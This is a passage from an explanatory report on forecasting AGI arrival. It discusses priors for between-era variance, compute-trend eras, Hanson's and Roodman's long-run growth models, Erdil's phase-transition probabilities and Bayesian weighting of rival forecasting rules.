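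With three eras, the likelihood falls as 1/τ² and the area under it is finite, so a flat prior works in principle. Gelman (2006), in *Prior distributions for variance parameters in hierarchical models*, showed how it works in practice, using experimental estimates from eight schools of how many points their coaching added to scores on the SAT, an American university admissions test. The test is scored from 200 to 800, and Gelman took 100 points as a realistic upper limit for the spread between schools.

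With all eight schools, the flat prior gave a sensible posterior, mostly below 20 points with a slight tail above. Gelman then kept only the first three schools. Florida State University's *The 8 Schools Problem* lists their estimated gains as 28, 8 and −3 points, with standard errors of 15, 10 and 16. The gains vary about as much as we would expect from the standard errors alone, so the schools may not differ at all. Yet the flat prior gave a posterior with a very long tail that included unreasonably large spreads. A forecaster using it would pool the schools too little.

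Gelman recommends the flat prior only when there are about five or more groups. With one or two groups, using it means concluding that the spread is infinite and that nothing should be pooled. Gelman finds this partly reasonable, since two groups give little information about how much to pool, but thinks it awkward that the choice of prior determines the answer before anyone has seen the data.

### A prior that only looks vague

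For years the usual alternative was an inverse-gamma prior on τ² with both parameters set to a tiny value such as 0.001. Software manuals used it in their examples, and it made the calculations easy. It also looks uninformative because it is nearly flat in log τ.

The logarithmic scale causes this problem. However many groups there are, measurement error could explain some of the differences between their measured rates, so the likelihood stays above zero as τ approaches zero. On a logarithmic scale, the values near zero cover an infinite range, so a flat prior puts most of its weight on them, and the tiny setting determines where that range ends. In the eight-schools example, setting both of the prior's settings to 0.001 gave a posterior with a sharp peak near zero. Setting them to 1 concentrated the prior between about 0.5 and 5 points, and the posterior closely matched the prior. Neither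 result reflected the range of spreads that the data supported.

Gelman preferred the half-Cauchy distribution, which is highest at zero and falls slowly. For the three schools, a half-Cauchy with a scale of 25 points removed most of the unreasonable tail and left the low end of the posterior close to the likelihood. Polson and Scott (2012) also argued in *On the Half-Cauchy Prior for a Global Scale Parameter* that the half-Cauchy should replace the inverse-gamma as the default.

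A half-Cauchy still has a heavy tail, which matters more for ratios than for test points. *On weakly informative prior distributions for the heterogeneity parameter* (Röver, Bender and colleagues, 2020) compares it with a half-normal, the right-hand half of a bell curve, after scaling both to a median τ of 1. On a log scale, the half-normal puts 95% of groups within a factor of about 26 of the average. For the half-Cauchy, that factor is more than 24,000. Opinion has moved towards the lighter tail. *How about zero-excluding priors for hierarchical variance parameters to improve computation*, a 2018 post on Gelman's blog, lists the half-Cauchy among earlier choices and favors a half-normal with a scale of 1.

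### The compute trends under five priors

The table applies several of these priors to the two compute eras, with a flat prior on μ. Its last two columns are for an unseen next era, whose rate is a new draw from the same distribution. The AGI forecast assumes that a new era begins in 2027, that γ = 100, and that trials accumulate in proportion to compute doublings. A year in the slow era counts as one trial, so a year in the fast era counts as 3.7. If the fast era continued instead, the chance of AGI by the end of 2036 would be 15%.

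| Prior on τ | Posterior median of τ | Fast era's doubling time | Next era's doubling time, 80% range | AGI by end of 2036 in a new era, 80% range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half-normal, scale 0.2 | 0.39 | 6.6 months | 5.9 to 22 months | 4% to 15% |
| Half-normal, scale 0.5 | 0.66 | 6.1 months | 3.8 to 33 months | 3% to 21% |
| Half-normal, scale 1 | 0.94 | 5.9 months | 2.2 to 55 months | 2% to 31% |
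| Half-Cauchy, scale 1 | 1.10 | 5.9 months | 1.3 to 95 months | 1% to 44% |
| Inverse-gamma, 0.001 | 1.33 | 5.9 months | 0.4 to 330 months | under 1% to 73% |

The fast era's own rate hardly depends on the prior. It is estimated from 72 systems, and the measured 5.7 months is precise enough that pooling barely changes it under any prior except the tightest. A forecaster who expects the present era to last can therefore use its measured rate without worrying much about τ.

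The forecast for a new era, however, depends on the prior. The chance that it will be faster than the present one is 9% under the tightest prior, 27% under the half-normal with a scale of 1 and 30% under the half-Cauchy. With the inverse-gamma prior, the 80% range for the doubling time runs from less than two weeks to 27 years. In the schools example, the failure was at spreads near zero. The compute data rule out a spread that small, so the prior's weight goes into the upper tail instead.

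All five priors put the middle of the range for the next era at about 11 months, which would give an 8% chance of AGI by the end of 2036. The middle falls there because eras are assumed to be draws from one common distribution, with the slow era counting as much as the fast one. Under the random walk that Koop and Potter preferred, the range would centre on the present 5.7 months, but its width would still depend on a spread estimated from a single step.

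### When every era has zero arrivals

Compute at least gives each era a measured rate. Arrival records give only years without AGI, which contain almost no information about τ.

In the running example, let each era's log hazard be drawn separately from a normal distribution with spread τ. The forecaster must also choose the distribution's centre, and could set either the median or the mean hazard to 1% a year. The table shows the probability of 55 slow years and 15 fast years without AGI under each version.

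| Between-era spread τ | Probability of the record, median hazard 1% | Probability of the record, mean hazard 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 0.5 | 48% | 52% |
| 1 | 43% | 57% |
| 2 | 37% | 74% |

With a half-normal prior of scale 1, the median of τ starts at 0.67. If the median hazard stays fixed, the record lowers it to 0.62, because a larger spread adds some very high hazards, which 70 years of failure count against. If the mean hazard stays fixed, the record raises it to 0.76, because a larger spread pushes most hazards below 1%, which makes failure more likely. So even the direction of the change depends on a convention. Both effects concern the level of the hazard, and a single era of 70 years would also produce them.

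An estimate of τ from arrival data therefore depends almost entirely on the prior. The discount weight on old failures had the same problem for the same reason.

### Borrowing the spread from elsewhere

Medical statisticians often have only two or three trials of a treatment, so they have learned to use outside evidence about τ. In *Meta-analysis with a single study*, van Zwet, Wiȩcek and Gelman (2025) did this for cases where only one trial was available. They estimated how τ varies across 1,635 medical meta-analyses, studies that combine several trials of one treatment, and used the result as a prior. They also estimated a prior for the size of treatment effects.

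They tested the method on simulated trials modelled on the real ones. When an analyst assumed that τ was zero, the usual 95% intervals contained a treatment's true average effect only 82% of the time. The borrowed priors raised this to 93% and cut the mean squared error by more than half, although much of the reduction in error came from the prior on effect sizes. Rhodes, Turner and Higgins (2015), in *Predictive distributions were developed for the extent of heterogeneity in meta-analyses*, used 6,492 meta-analyses to provide similar priors for particular medical settings.

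Nobody appears to have built the equivalent for technology. It would need data on many technologies, with several eras for each and a rate for each era. The spread of 0.15 from Farmer and Lafond's data can't be used instead, because it describes differences between technologies, not between eras of one technology, and is in yearly log cost rather than ratios. Borrowing from other technologies also requires AI's eras to differ from one another about as much as theirs do, which someone who expects AI to speed up its own development will reject.

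Until such a collection exists, a forecaster can choose a prior for τ by deciding what ratios between eras' rates are plausible, as Röver and colleagues suggest. A half-normal prior with a scale of 0.5 implies that 95% of eras have rates within a factor of three of the average, and a scale of 1 widens this to a factor of nine. Most people will find these ratios easier to judge than a value of τ.

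### Cutting history into more eras

Splitting an era is one way to get more of them. Sevilla and colleagues also fitted the years after 2010 in two halves, and found that compute doubled every 5.3 months from 2010 to 2016 and, for models of regular scale, every 5.9 months from 2016 to 2022. Treating these halves as separate eras, alongside the era before 2010, gives three rates, so even the flat prior yields a proper posterior.

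But nothing happened in 2016 to make the regular-scale trend a new draw. Sevilla and colleagues describe it as continuing without interruption. The model nevertheless treats the two halves as independent evidence that eras tend to be fast and similar, and the more finely one cuts, the stronger this false evidence becomes:

| How the record is cut | Standard deviation of log doubling times | Average doubling time |
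|---|---|---|
| One slow era, one fast era | 0.93 | 11.0 months |
| One slow era, fast era in two halves | 0.77 | 8.7 months |
| One slow era, fast era in four equal-paced pieces | 0.59 | 7.4 months |

The figures ignore measurement error, and the averages are geometric. The last row hypothetically splits the fast era into four pieces, each with a doubling time of 5.7 months. The split adds no information about history, yet it cuts the apparent spread by more than a third and makes the expected next era much faster. Splitting the slow era instead would make the next era look slower.

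A forecaster can avoid this by nesting the pieces inside eras, with one spread for pieces of the same era and another for the eras themselves. Extra pieces then improve the estimate of the first spread, but the second is still estimated from only two eras. Linking neighbouring pieces with a random walk is also reasonable, although most of its steps will be small and will give little information about the size of the next big one.

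A real third era would help more, but people don't agree on one. Sevilla and colleagues propose a separate trend for very large models from late 2015, with training compute doubling every 9.9 months. Adding it to the original two eras gives a standard deviation of 0.66. However, the third trend rests on 16 models and overlaps in time with the second, and Sevilla and colleagues are not confident that the two are distinct.

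### More indicators, or a range of spreads

Another remedy is to measure the same eras in several ways, such as by training compute, benchmark scores and the cost of a fixed task. This protects against the quirks of any one series and gives a better estimate of how much progress sped up, but it adds much less information about τ. More compute raises benchmark scores, so the indicators mostly reflect the same speed-up. A model that treated three indicators as three independent pairs of eras would count one event three times. As the compute example showed, even measuring a single break perfectly barely narrows the range for τ.

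The easiest remedy is to report the forecast at several values of τ. For the compute eras, the chance that the next era will be faster than the present one is 14% at τ = 0.5, 29% at τ = 1 and 39% at τ = 2. Readers can then see how much the forecast depends on a judgement about τ, and those with their own view can use the matching probability. However, this gives no single probability to act on, and the benefit is lost if a forecaster reports only the convenient value. To get one number, forecasters can average over a prior on τ, provided that they state the prior and show how the result changes when they double or halve its scale.

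### Warning signs in the software

For two eras, a forecaster can calculate the posterior by trying many values of τ, as was done for the tables above. Larger models need a sampler, a program that moves through the possible parameter values and visits each region in proportion to its posterior probability. When information about τ is weak, the sampler often runs into numerical problems.

The cause is the shape of the posterior. The eras' rates can lie far apart when τ is large, but must all lie very close to μ when τ is close to zero, so the plausible rates form a funnel when plotted against log τ. Most modern samplers use Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, which treats the current parameter values as the position of a particle and simulates its motion in small steps. Betancourt and Girolami (2013), in *Hamiltonian Monte Carlo for Hierarchical Models*, explain that the simulation is stable only if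 the steps are short enough for the curvature of the posterior. In the simplest version, with eras that have almost no data of their own, the step must be shorter than 2τ, so a step that suits τ = 1 is far too long at τ = 0.01.

When the step is too long, the simulated path veers far off course, and the software reports a divergent transition. Divergences near small values of τ mean the sampler is failing to explore the neck. The estimate of τ is then likely to be too high, and the model will give too much weight to the latest era's own data. Fernandez-de-Retana and Almeida (2026), in *Sampling the Funnel*, warn that when the sampler is stuck in the mouth, the usual plots of its path can still look normal. In a case study of the eight-schools model by the developers of Stan, a widely used statistics program, divergences were the first sign of the bias.

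The first thing to try is a smaller step size, which Betancourt and Girolami advise reducing until the estimates settle and divergences become rare. The other standard repair is to write each era's rate as μ + τη and sample η instead, since η has a standard normal prior whatever the value of τ. This removes the funnel when the eras have little data, as with arrival records. When each era has precise data, the funnel can reappear in the new coordinates, so the original form may work better for the compute trends.

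These repairs fix the calculation but don't add information about τ, so a sampler can run without warnings even when τ comes entirely from the prior. Röver and colleagues give a medical example with two trials of a drug for children with liver transplants. The data were compatible with any τ from zero to 10 or even 20, and the posterior looked almost the same as the prior. The simplest check is to plot the prior and posterior together. If the curves nearly coincide, or if the forecast changes a lot when the prior's scale doubles, τ comes from the forecaster's choice of prior rather than the data, and the forecaster should report this.

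## Growth modes as a model of the next transition

AI research has had too few eras to estimate how much eras differ. Economic history is far longer, and some forecasters divide it into eras, each with much faster growth than the one before. They ask when the next era will begin and whether AI will start it.

### Hanson's three modes

The economist Robin Hanson (1998), in *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, fitted this idea to 54 estimates of world product (the value of everything people produce) covering the past two million years. Nobody recorded output for most of that time, so the economic historian Brad De Long inferred it from population, since most people lived near subsistence. Hanson replaced De Long's oldest population figures with more recent estimates.

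In a growth mode, output doubles at a constant interval. Hanson's simplest model adds several quantities that each grow exponentially. The slow ones start larger, so a fast one contributes little to the total for a long time before it becomes the largest part. With four terms, the model's average error was 1.8%, compared with 10% for a hyperbolic curve, which accelerates smoothly. The hyperbolic curve reached infinity in 2004.

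One of the four terms had no obvious meaning and seemed to be there only to soften the change from farming to industry. Hanson therefore preferred three terms, combining each pair x and y as

(x^a + y^a)^(1/a).

When a = 1, this is the plain sum. Larger values of a make the changeover more sudden, and values near zero make it very gradual. The estimates of a were 2.4 for the arrival of farming and 0.094 for industry. Hanson also treated the growth of animal brains as an earlier mode.

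| Mode | Doubling time | Began to dominate | Speed-up over previous mode | Doublings of output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brain size | 34 million years | 550 million BC | unknown | about 16 (of brain size) |
| Foraging | 224,000 years | 2 million BC | 152-fold | 8.9 |
| Farming | 909 years | 4856 BC | 246-fold | 7.6 |
| Industry | 6.3 years | AD 2020 | 144-fold | more than 9.2 by 2000 |

### A speed and a date for the next mode

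To forecast the next growth mode, Hanson assumed that its speed-up would resemble the earlier ones. Dividing the industrial doubling time of 6.3 years by each of the three earlier speed-ups gives a world economy that doubles every 1.3 to 2.3 weeks.

Hanson estimates the date of the next transition from the number of doublings that earlier growth modes lasted. Farming dominated for about 6,900 years, or 7.6 doublings of 909 years each. If industry also lasts 7.6 doublings, at 6.3 years each, it will dominate for 48 years from 2020, and Hanson puts the transition at 2067. Using foraging's 8.9 doublings instead gives 2075, and using the 16 doublings of brain size gives 2120.

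Other ways of counting give very different dates. When Hanson compared how much each mode had multiplied world product, the farming and foraging precedents gave 1976 and 1996. Those dates had already passed because industry had multiplied world product by more than either earlier mode. The four-term model gave 1963, 2032, 2066 or 2162, with a new doubling time of between under three weeks and four years.

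The published forecast also changed. In June 1998, Hanson's *Long-Run Growth Trends* forecast a transition within about 50 years to a doubling time between one month and four years. In 2006, *Next Really Big Enormous Thing* forecast a transition within about 70 years to a doubling time of 7 to 16 days. No new growth mode had begun in between, so the changes came from the modelling and the historical estimates.

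Hanson ran one hindcast using only data up to 1900. The four-term model predicted that output would grow 35-fold over the next century, and the preferred three-term model predicted 22-fold. Output actually grew 37-fold. The three-term model got industry's doubling time almost exactly right but dated the takeover to 2060 instead of 2020. Hanson concluded that the model's timing is less reliable than its growth rates.

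A new mode might also give little warning. In Hanson's illustration, the world's growth rate rises in 2041 by a barely noticeable 6% of its previous level. By 2047 the economy has grown by a larger factor than in the previous two million years.

### From two past phases to a probability

Hanson gave sample dates for the next transition without assigning them probabilities. Ege Erdil, a co-author of the time-invariant version of Laplace's rule, estimated probabilities in *Phase transitions and AGI*, an essay for a contest at the forecasting site Metaculus. Erdil assumed that a phase has a constant but unknown chance of ending with each doubling of world product. This chance is much like the exit probability in a Markov-switching model, but per doubling instead of per year.

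The prior is the same 1/λ density that Sevilla and Erdil used. The data are two completed phases, of 8.9 and 7.5 doublings, and an industrial phase that has lasted about 10 so far. Together they make 26.4 doublings with two endings, so the gamma formula from the piecewise model gives

chance of no new phase in the next m doublings = (26.4/(26.4 + m))².

The chance of a new phase within the next two doublings (m = 2) is 14%. Erdil took a doubling to last about 20 years, so two doublings cover roughly the next four decades. The median wait is about 11 doublings, or more than two centuries.

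Erdil also tried a Pareto distribution, which allows for much longer phases, but preferred the exponential one because a phase of thousands of doublings is probably physically impossible. Hanson reasoned that past phases show a typical length and that the industrial phase is already overdue to end. Neither of Erdil's distributions captures this, so the table adds two lognormal distributions that do. Both have a median of 8.2 doublings, the geometric mean of the two past phases. All four rows are conditional on the present phase having already reached ten doublings.

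| Distribution of phase lengths | New phase within 10 years | Within 40 years |
|---|---|---|
| Pareto | 1% | 5% |
| Exponential | 4% | 14% |
| Lognormal, typical spread a factor of 2 | 7% | 25% |
| Lognormal, typical spread a factor of 1.35 | 19% | 60% |

Under the exponential model, ten doublings without an ending are evidence that phases last a long time, but under the narrow lognormal they mean that the current phase is near its end. Two completed phases are too few to show which model is right, just as two eras were too few to determine the between-era spread.

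Erdil used the 14% probability to argue against forecasts of imminent transformation. Raising it to 50% would take evidence about six times as likely if a new phase begins within two doublings as if it does not, and Erdil thought AI progress at the time fell far short of that. A ratio of six is not extreme, however, and one clear demonstration that AI can replace most human labor would probably reach it. The calculation is therefore more useful for stating how much evidence a forecaster needs than for ruling a forecast out.

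### Roodman's smooth alternative

If growth has accelerated all along, there may be no modes to count. Roodman (2020), in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, built the most careful model of this kind. Its core is a growth rate that rises with the size of the economy, Y:

growth rate = s × Y^B.

If B is zero, growth is exponential. If B is positive, each doubling takes less time than the one before. With Roodman's preferred estimate of 0.55, each takes 68% as long, so infinitely many doublings fit into about 3.2 times the length of the first, and the curve reaches infinity on a definite date.

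Roodman added a constant rate of depreciation, δ, and random shocks:

dY = (sY^(1+B) + δY)dt + σ√(Y × Y^(1+B))dW.

Here dt is a tiny step of time, dW is a random disturbance and σ sets its size. A plague or an early invention changes Y and therefore all later growth. Roodman chose the parameters that made the historical estimates of output most probable, each given the one before it.

Fitted to data from 10,000 BC to 2019, the model gives a median date of 2047 for infinite output and a chance of about 1 in 10^69 that growth never explodes. In *Modeling the Human Trajectory*, a plain-language account of the work, Roodman (2020) interprets the infinity as a sign that the human economy is unstable and could surge or collapse, not as a literal prediction. In a related model with several inputs, output took off and then crashed when Roodman added natural resources that production can deplete.

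The model fits the data well overall but poorly over the last two centuries, which matter most. Roodman repeatedly refitted the model to the data before a given date and forecast the next observation. Output in 1820, 1870 and 1913 was above the 90th percentile of the forecasts, and all four observations since 1990 were low relative to the forecasts. Roodman concluded that nineteenth-century growth broke with the past.

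Recent growth is well below what the model's forecast requires. Ignoring shocks and depreciation, the time left before world product becomes infinite is 1/(B × growth rate), so an explosion in 2047 requires growth of about 6.5% a year in 2019. World product doubled between 2000 and 2019, which is 3.7% a year. Starting from that rate, the same B gives an explosion in about 2069. Roodman's median was 2031 with data only up to 2000, and adding the next 19 years of data made it 16 years later.

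Hanson's preferred fit has the same problem. It implies that growth at the 2020 changeover should be midway between the farming and industrial rates, or about 5.5% a year. Actual growth is only about 4.4%, even with De Long's allowance for better and more varied goods. A simpler mode model, in which industrial growth reached its present rate long ago, avoids this failure but lacks the 6.3-year doubling time behind Hanson's forecast of a doubling every week or two.

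### Which data could separate the two views

The period between the start of farming and the start of industry is the best place to test whether growth came in separate modes or accelerated smoothly. Output should have doubled at a steady pace throughout if farming was a single mode, whereas smooth acceleration should have shortened the doubling time long before the first factories.

In *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, Ben Garfinkel found no clear acceleration in population figures up to 1700. In the paper's discussion, he reported a range for B of roughly −0.2 to 0.5, which includes plain exponential growth.

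A critic replied that the comparison should use longer spans. If output grew fivefold from AD 1 to 1700, the same pace would imply about 13,000-fold growth over the previous 10,000 years, far more than anyone believes, so growth must have sped up. But the critic also noted that the figure for AD 1 could be badly wrong. If output only doubled between AD 1 and 1500, the same pace would imply about 100-fold growth over the earlier period, which is plausible. The case for acceleration within the farming era therefore depends heavily on the estimate for AD 1.

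Similar arguments followed Erdil's essay. Erdil objected that hyperbolic growth cannot explain two centuries of nearly constant growth in output per person in Britain and the United States. A commenter replied that British output per person roughly doubled in the nineteenth century and grew fivefold in the twentieth, and that Britain's total output had already grown 0.6% a year between 1476 and 1781, which was very fast for a farming society. Erdil agreed that Britain's earlier growth was evidence for a smoother path and said the picture was less clear than it had seemed.

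A good fit to the world output totals does little to show whether growth came in separate modes or accelerated smoothly. AI Impacts' *Historical economic growth trends* describes growth rates in De Long's series as rising roughly in line with the size of the economy, while Hanson fits separate modes to much the same numbers. Hanson's curve should also fit better than Roodman's because it has eight adjustable parameters rather than four. A smooth process with large random shocks will also produce bursts that look like revolutions in hindsight, and with only two bursts, it is hard to tell whether they were too big to be chance.

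A fairer test would fit both models to the data up to each century, forecast the next hundred years and score the forecasts. A commenter on Erdil's essay proposed this and expected the smooth model to win. Erdil thought it might, but he thought a phase model would still be better at predicting whether output is about to multiply far faster than its recent doubling time suggests. History contains at most two such accelerations, so even in this test, the scores on that question would depend mostly on how low a probability each model gave to an acceleration when none followed.

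In the discussion of Garfinkel's work, Roodman granted that acceleration may be best seen as episodic, but saw no simple theory that generates episodes. Roodman also pointed out that growth modes do not rule out an explosion, because Hanson's reasoning can be repeated for each new mode. If the next mode doubled output every two weeks and lasted eight doublings, another would follow in about four months. If that one were a hundred times faster again, its eight doublings would take little more than a day.

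If growth accelerates smoothly, the steady growth of recent decades is evidence that the economy has departed from its old accelerating trend, and an AI forecaster should predict a later explosion. If growth instead comes in distinct modes, steady growth is normal right up to the next break, so it provides little evidence about when the break will come.

### How much rests on prehistoric numbers

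In *Testing My Growth Model*, Hanson calls the data on animals, foragers and early farmers pretty poor. Roodman found specific faults in them. Hanson's population figure for two million years ago comes from genetic evidence about a breeding population, which may have been much smaller than the number of people alive. The next figure, half a million people, appears to result from an arithmetic error, since multiplying the population density and land area behind it gives nearly ten million.

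Roodman also doubts De Long's method of inferring income from population growth, because it extends a pattern from the nineteenth and early twentieth centuries to times when most people lived at subsistence. By this method, income per person rose from $404 to $494 over the first thousand years AD. Later estimates by the economic historian Angus Maddison show it falling slightly, from $467 to $453.

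These problems matter most for Hanson's speed forecast. Erdil notes that the foraging phase may have been ten times shorter than Hanson assumed. If it contained the same number of doublings, growth during foraging was about 1,500 times as fast as brain growth, and growth during farming was only 25 times as fast as during foraging. The forecast doubling time then widens from 1.3–2.3 weeks to anywhere between a day and a half and three months. Erdil's 14% would not change, because it depends only on the number of doublings.

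That number is uncertain too, but it has less effect. Roodman uses an older estimate of 125,000 people a million years ago, which leaves only about five doublings before farming. With five doublings, Erdil's formula gives 16% instead of 14%, while Hanson's foraging-based date moves from 2075 to about 2051.

Moderate errors in the estimates change Roodman's own forecast only slightly. Lowering the estimates in proportion to their uncertainty, which cuts the oldest by nearly two-thirds, moves the median explosion date from 2047 to 2050, and raising them in the same way moves it to 2043. The choice of period matters more. Including the million years before 10,000 BC gives 2041 if the recent data are ten-yearly and 2060 if they are annual. With annual data, the longer series also implies a 98% chance that early humans would never have reached takeoff, which is a good reason to doubt that one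 set of parameters fits the whole series.

### From a new growth mode to AGI

These models forecast world output and contain no information about AI, so a forecaster has to add the link to AGI by judgement. Erdil gave a 65% chance that, if a new phase began within about a century, transformative AI would be the cause. AI was the only visible candidate, but industry was not growing unusually fast in 1400, and nobody then could have identified it as the next mode. Hanson mentions computers that replace most human labor and nanotechnology as possible causes.

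The economic argument for choosing AI as the cause of the next transition is reasonable. Coefficient Giving's *Could advanced AI drive explosive economic growth* explains that standard growth models typically predict explosive growth if machines can substitute very effectively for workers. More machines produce more output, which pays for more machines, without waiting for the population to grow. This supports inferring a new growth mode from the arrival of AGI. The reverse inference is weaker, although Erdil argues that an economy growing ten times faster would soon develop AGI even if something else had started the boom.

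AGI could also exist for years before companies had built enough chips, power plants and robots for it to change world output. In the running example, Erdil's exponential model gives a 3.7% chance of a new phase by the end of 2036, and multiplying by 65% gives 2.4% for one caused by AI. If AGI came ten years before the change in growth, the chance of AGI by the end of 2036 would be 4.7%, since the new phase could then begin as late as 2046. With no lag, the four distributions in the table above give chances from under 1% to 13%.

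Erdil's forecast departed from the outside view. On the Dwarkesh Podcast in 2025, Erdil expected AI that could do everything a remote worker does by around 2045, about one doubling of the world economy away. The phase model gives a 7% chance of a new phase within one doubling, and raising that to even odds requires evidence with a likelihood ratio of about 13 to 1.

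## Combining rival models into one AGI forecast

In the running example, the chance that AGI arrives by the end of 2036 ranges from 2.6% to nearly 40%, depending on the model. A forecaster who finds several models plausible can take a weighted average of their forecasts. The weights have to change over time, because the models assigned different probabilities to AGI having arrived already.

### Updating the weights

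Davidson calls a full set of inputs to the semi-informative prior an update rule, and places a hyperprior over several such rules. The forecaster gives each rule an initial weight, then applies Bayes' theorem:

new weight ∝ initial weight × chance the rule gave to no AGI so far.

The forecast is the average of the rules' forecasts under the new weights. The initial weights should not reflect the fact that AGI has not arrived, because the formula already accounts for it. A forecaster who gives an optimistic rule a low initial weight because it predicted AGI by 1970 will penalize the rule twice for the same error.

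In one test, Davidson gave equal initial weights to three first-trial probabilities, with calendar-year trials counted from 1956:

| First-trial probability | Chance of no AGI by 2020 | Weight in 2020 | AGI by 2036 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/10 | 12% | 7.4% | 18% |
| 1/100 | 61% | 36% | 8.9% |
| 1/1000 | 94% | 56% | 1.5% |

Fixed equal weights give a forecast of 9.5%, and updated weights give 5.4%. Most of the drop comes from the 1/10 rule losing weight, because it had implied that AGI was very likely by 2020. If the forecaster considers only 1/100 and 1/1000, the two ends of Davidson's preferred range, updating lowers the forecast from 5.2% to 4.4%.

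### Why fixed weights contradict themselves

The weights on rival models need to be updated as evidence arrives, though Davidson at first thought this might be optional. A thought experiment about a red button shows why. Someone has tossed a coin out of sight. If it landed heads, each press of the button has an 80% chance of making a popping sound, and if it landed tails, a 1% chance. The first press therefore has a 40.5% chance of making a sound. If it is silent, the chance that the coin landed heads falls to 17%, and the chance of a sound on the second press falls to 14%. If the weights were fixed at 50% each, the forecast would stay at 40.5% after any number of silent presses.

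A second version of the button shows the contradiction. This button either sounds on half of all presses or never sounds, and Alex gives each possibility a fixed weight of 50%. Alex must therefore give at least a 50% chance to the first three presses being silent, because a button that never sounds guarantees it. But Alex also gives each press a 25% chance of a sound, which makes the chance of three silent presses 0.75³, or about 42%.

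A bookmaker could profit from this. A bet that pays $1 if any of the three presses makes a sound is worth 58 cents to Alex by the press-by-press calculation, but only 44 cents if Alex works out the three-press chance under each possibility and then averages. The bookmaker can sell Alex the bet for 58 cents and buy it back for 44. A forecaster with fixed weights on two AGI models has the same problem, because averaging the models every year gives a different ten-year forecast from averaging their ten-year forecasts.

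### How late start-times escape the penalty

Updating has much less effect on rules that begin counting late. Davidson combined a calendar-year rule that had a first-trial probability of 1/300 and a researcher-year rule that assumed 21% annual growth, giving each half the initial weight. By 2020 the researcher-year rule's weight had fallen to 38% if it counted from 1956, but only to 48% if it counted from 2000. The combined forecast for 2036 was 6.8% with the 1956 start and 9.7% with the 2000 start.

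When the calendar-year rule was combined with the evolutionary anchor, the anchor's weight rose to 55%. The calendar-year rule had given AGI an 18% chance of arriving by 2020 and lost weight when AGI did not arrive, while the anchor had hardly any failures counted against it.

That gain is justified if AGI really had no chance before the late start-time, because a rule that gave it no chance in those years predicted the early failures perfectly. But a forecaster may restart the count simply because the early years seem uninformative about the later ones. In that case, the early years need their own prior, and the rule should lose weight if that prior made early success likely.

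The forecast can depend heavily on how a restarted model treats the years before its restart. In the running example, suppose we combine Laplace's rule using all 70 failures with Laplace's rule restarted in 2012, giving them equal initial weights. If the restarted rule treats AGI as impossible before 2012, its weight rises to 82% and the combined forecast is 34%. If it instead gives the slow era a separate Laplace prior, its weight falls to 7% and the combined forecast is 14%. With γ = 100, the two versions give forecasts of 7.1% and 6.8%, so the choice matters mainly for optimistic priors.

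### Giving some weight to impossibility

A hyperprior can also include the hypothesis that AGI is impossible. This hypothesis gave a probability of 1 to every year without AGI, so it gains weight until AGI arrives. Davidson tried giving it 20% of the initial weight and a calendar-year rule the other 80%:

| First-trial probability | Weight on impossibility by 2020 | AGI by 2036, impossibility included | AGI by 2036, impossibility left out |
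|---|---|---|---|
| 1/1000 | 21% | 1.2% | 1.5% |
| 1/300 | 23% | 3.2% | 4.2% |
| 1/100 | 29% | 6.3% | 8.9% |
| 1/50 | 37% | 7.9% | 12% |
| 1/10 | 67% | 5.9% | 18% |

Raising the first-trial probability from 1/50 to 1/10 lowers the final forecast, because someone who expected AGI within a decade or so and has waited 64 years has strong reason to suspect that it cannot be built. Davidson found such a large shift towards impossibility implausible, and took this as a strong reason to keep the first-trial probability below 1/20.

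Davidson's central estimate initially puts 30% weight on each of the three trial definitions (calendar years, researcher-years and compute) and 10% on impossibility. That 10% also covers the view that AGI has so many independent parts that a century of work had almost no chance of finishing them. The low-end estimate of 1% puts no weight on compute and 20% on impossibility, while the high-end estimate of 18% puts 40% each on compute and researcher-years. Davidson set all these weights by intuition.

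### The running example with several rules

Suppose a forecaster gives equal initial weights to two priors with γ = 100. One is the undivided prior, and the other counts 3.3 trials in each year of the fast era. By the end of 2026 the first has seen 70 failures and the second 104.5, so they gave these probabilities to the absence of AGI:

undivided: 99/169 = 0.586

3.3 trials per fast year: 99/203.5 = 0.486.

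Dividing each by their sum gives weights of 55% and 45%. The chance of AGI by the end of 2036 is then

0.55 × 5.6% + 0.45 × 14% = 9.4%.

Fixed weights would give 9.8%. The record hardly separates these two rules, because neither was confident that AGI would have arrived by now.

Updating the weights does more to separate rules that assume very different speed-ups. Suppose the forecaster splits the initial weight equally among rules that assume 1, 3.3, 10 and 100 trials per fast year. The average forecast is 20% with fixed weights and 14% with updated ones. The rule with 100 trials per fast year had given AGI a 94% chance of arriving by 2026, so its weight falls from 25% to 4%.

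Returning to the two-rule mixture, the forecaster may also doubt that the fast era will last. In the table, a fast era that ends drops back to one trial a year:

| Mixture | AGI by end of 2036 |
|---|---|
| Fast era continues | 9.4% |
| 6% yearly chance that the fast era ends | 8.4% |
| Fast era certain to end after 2030 | 7.0% |
| Fast era continues, 10% initial weight on impossibility | 7.8% |
| 6% yearly chance of ending, 10% initial weight on impossibility | 7.0% |

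Allowing for a possible end to the fast era lowers the forecast by only one percentage point here, partly because more than half the weight is on a prior with no fast era. Over twenty years, it lowers the forecast by about three points, from 17% to 14%.

The average hides the disagreement between the rules. Suppose a precaution is worth taking only if the chance of AGI by the end of 2036 is above 10%. The average of 9.4% is just below that threshold, although the chance is 14% under a rule with 45% of the weight. Someone who maximises expected value needs only the average, but the separate forecasts are worth publishing for anyone who wants to avoid a choice that would look very bad under any plausible rule.

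### A fault that all the rules share

Averaging cannot remove an error that every rule in the mixture shares, such as the constant chance of success per trial that all of Davidson's semi-informative priors assume. Davidson gives the longest answer to this objection in a reply to Alan Hájek and Jeremy Strasser, two of the academics who reviewed the study. Davidson argues, among other things, that models with several parts or steps gave similar forecasts.

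That agreement depends on not knowing how many parts remain. Davidson also calculated the chance of AGI by 2036 when the number is known, applying Laplace's rule to each part and assuming that the parts are independent and all remain unsolved after 64 years of work. The chance is 20% with one part left, 4% with two and 0.8% with three, because all the remaining parts must be solved within the same sixteen years.

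These numbers would be the same if AGI had required solving a thousand parts and researchers had already solved 997 of them. Because the model treats the parts as independent, 997 successes provide no evidence that the last three will be easy. Independence is hard to believe for AI, where one general method has often solved many problems at once. If the difficulties are related, progress on some parts should raise the estimated chance of solving the rest.

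Evidence about the remaining work could move the forecast a long way in either direction. A forecaster without such evidence may reasonably assume a constant chance per trial, but one who has it should include rules in which the chance changes. The era models do this to a limited extent by letting the yearly hazard change with the pace of research or the state of the field, but most cannot represent whether a field is two steps from its goal or ten.

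### Counting recent progress only once

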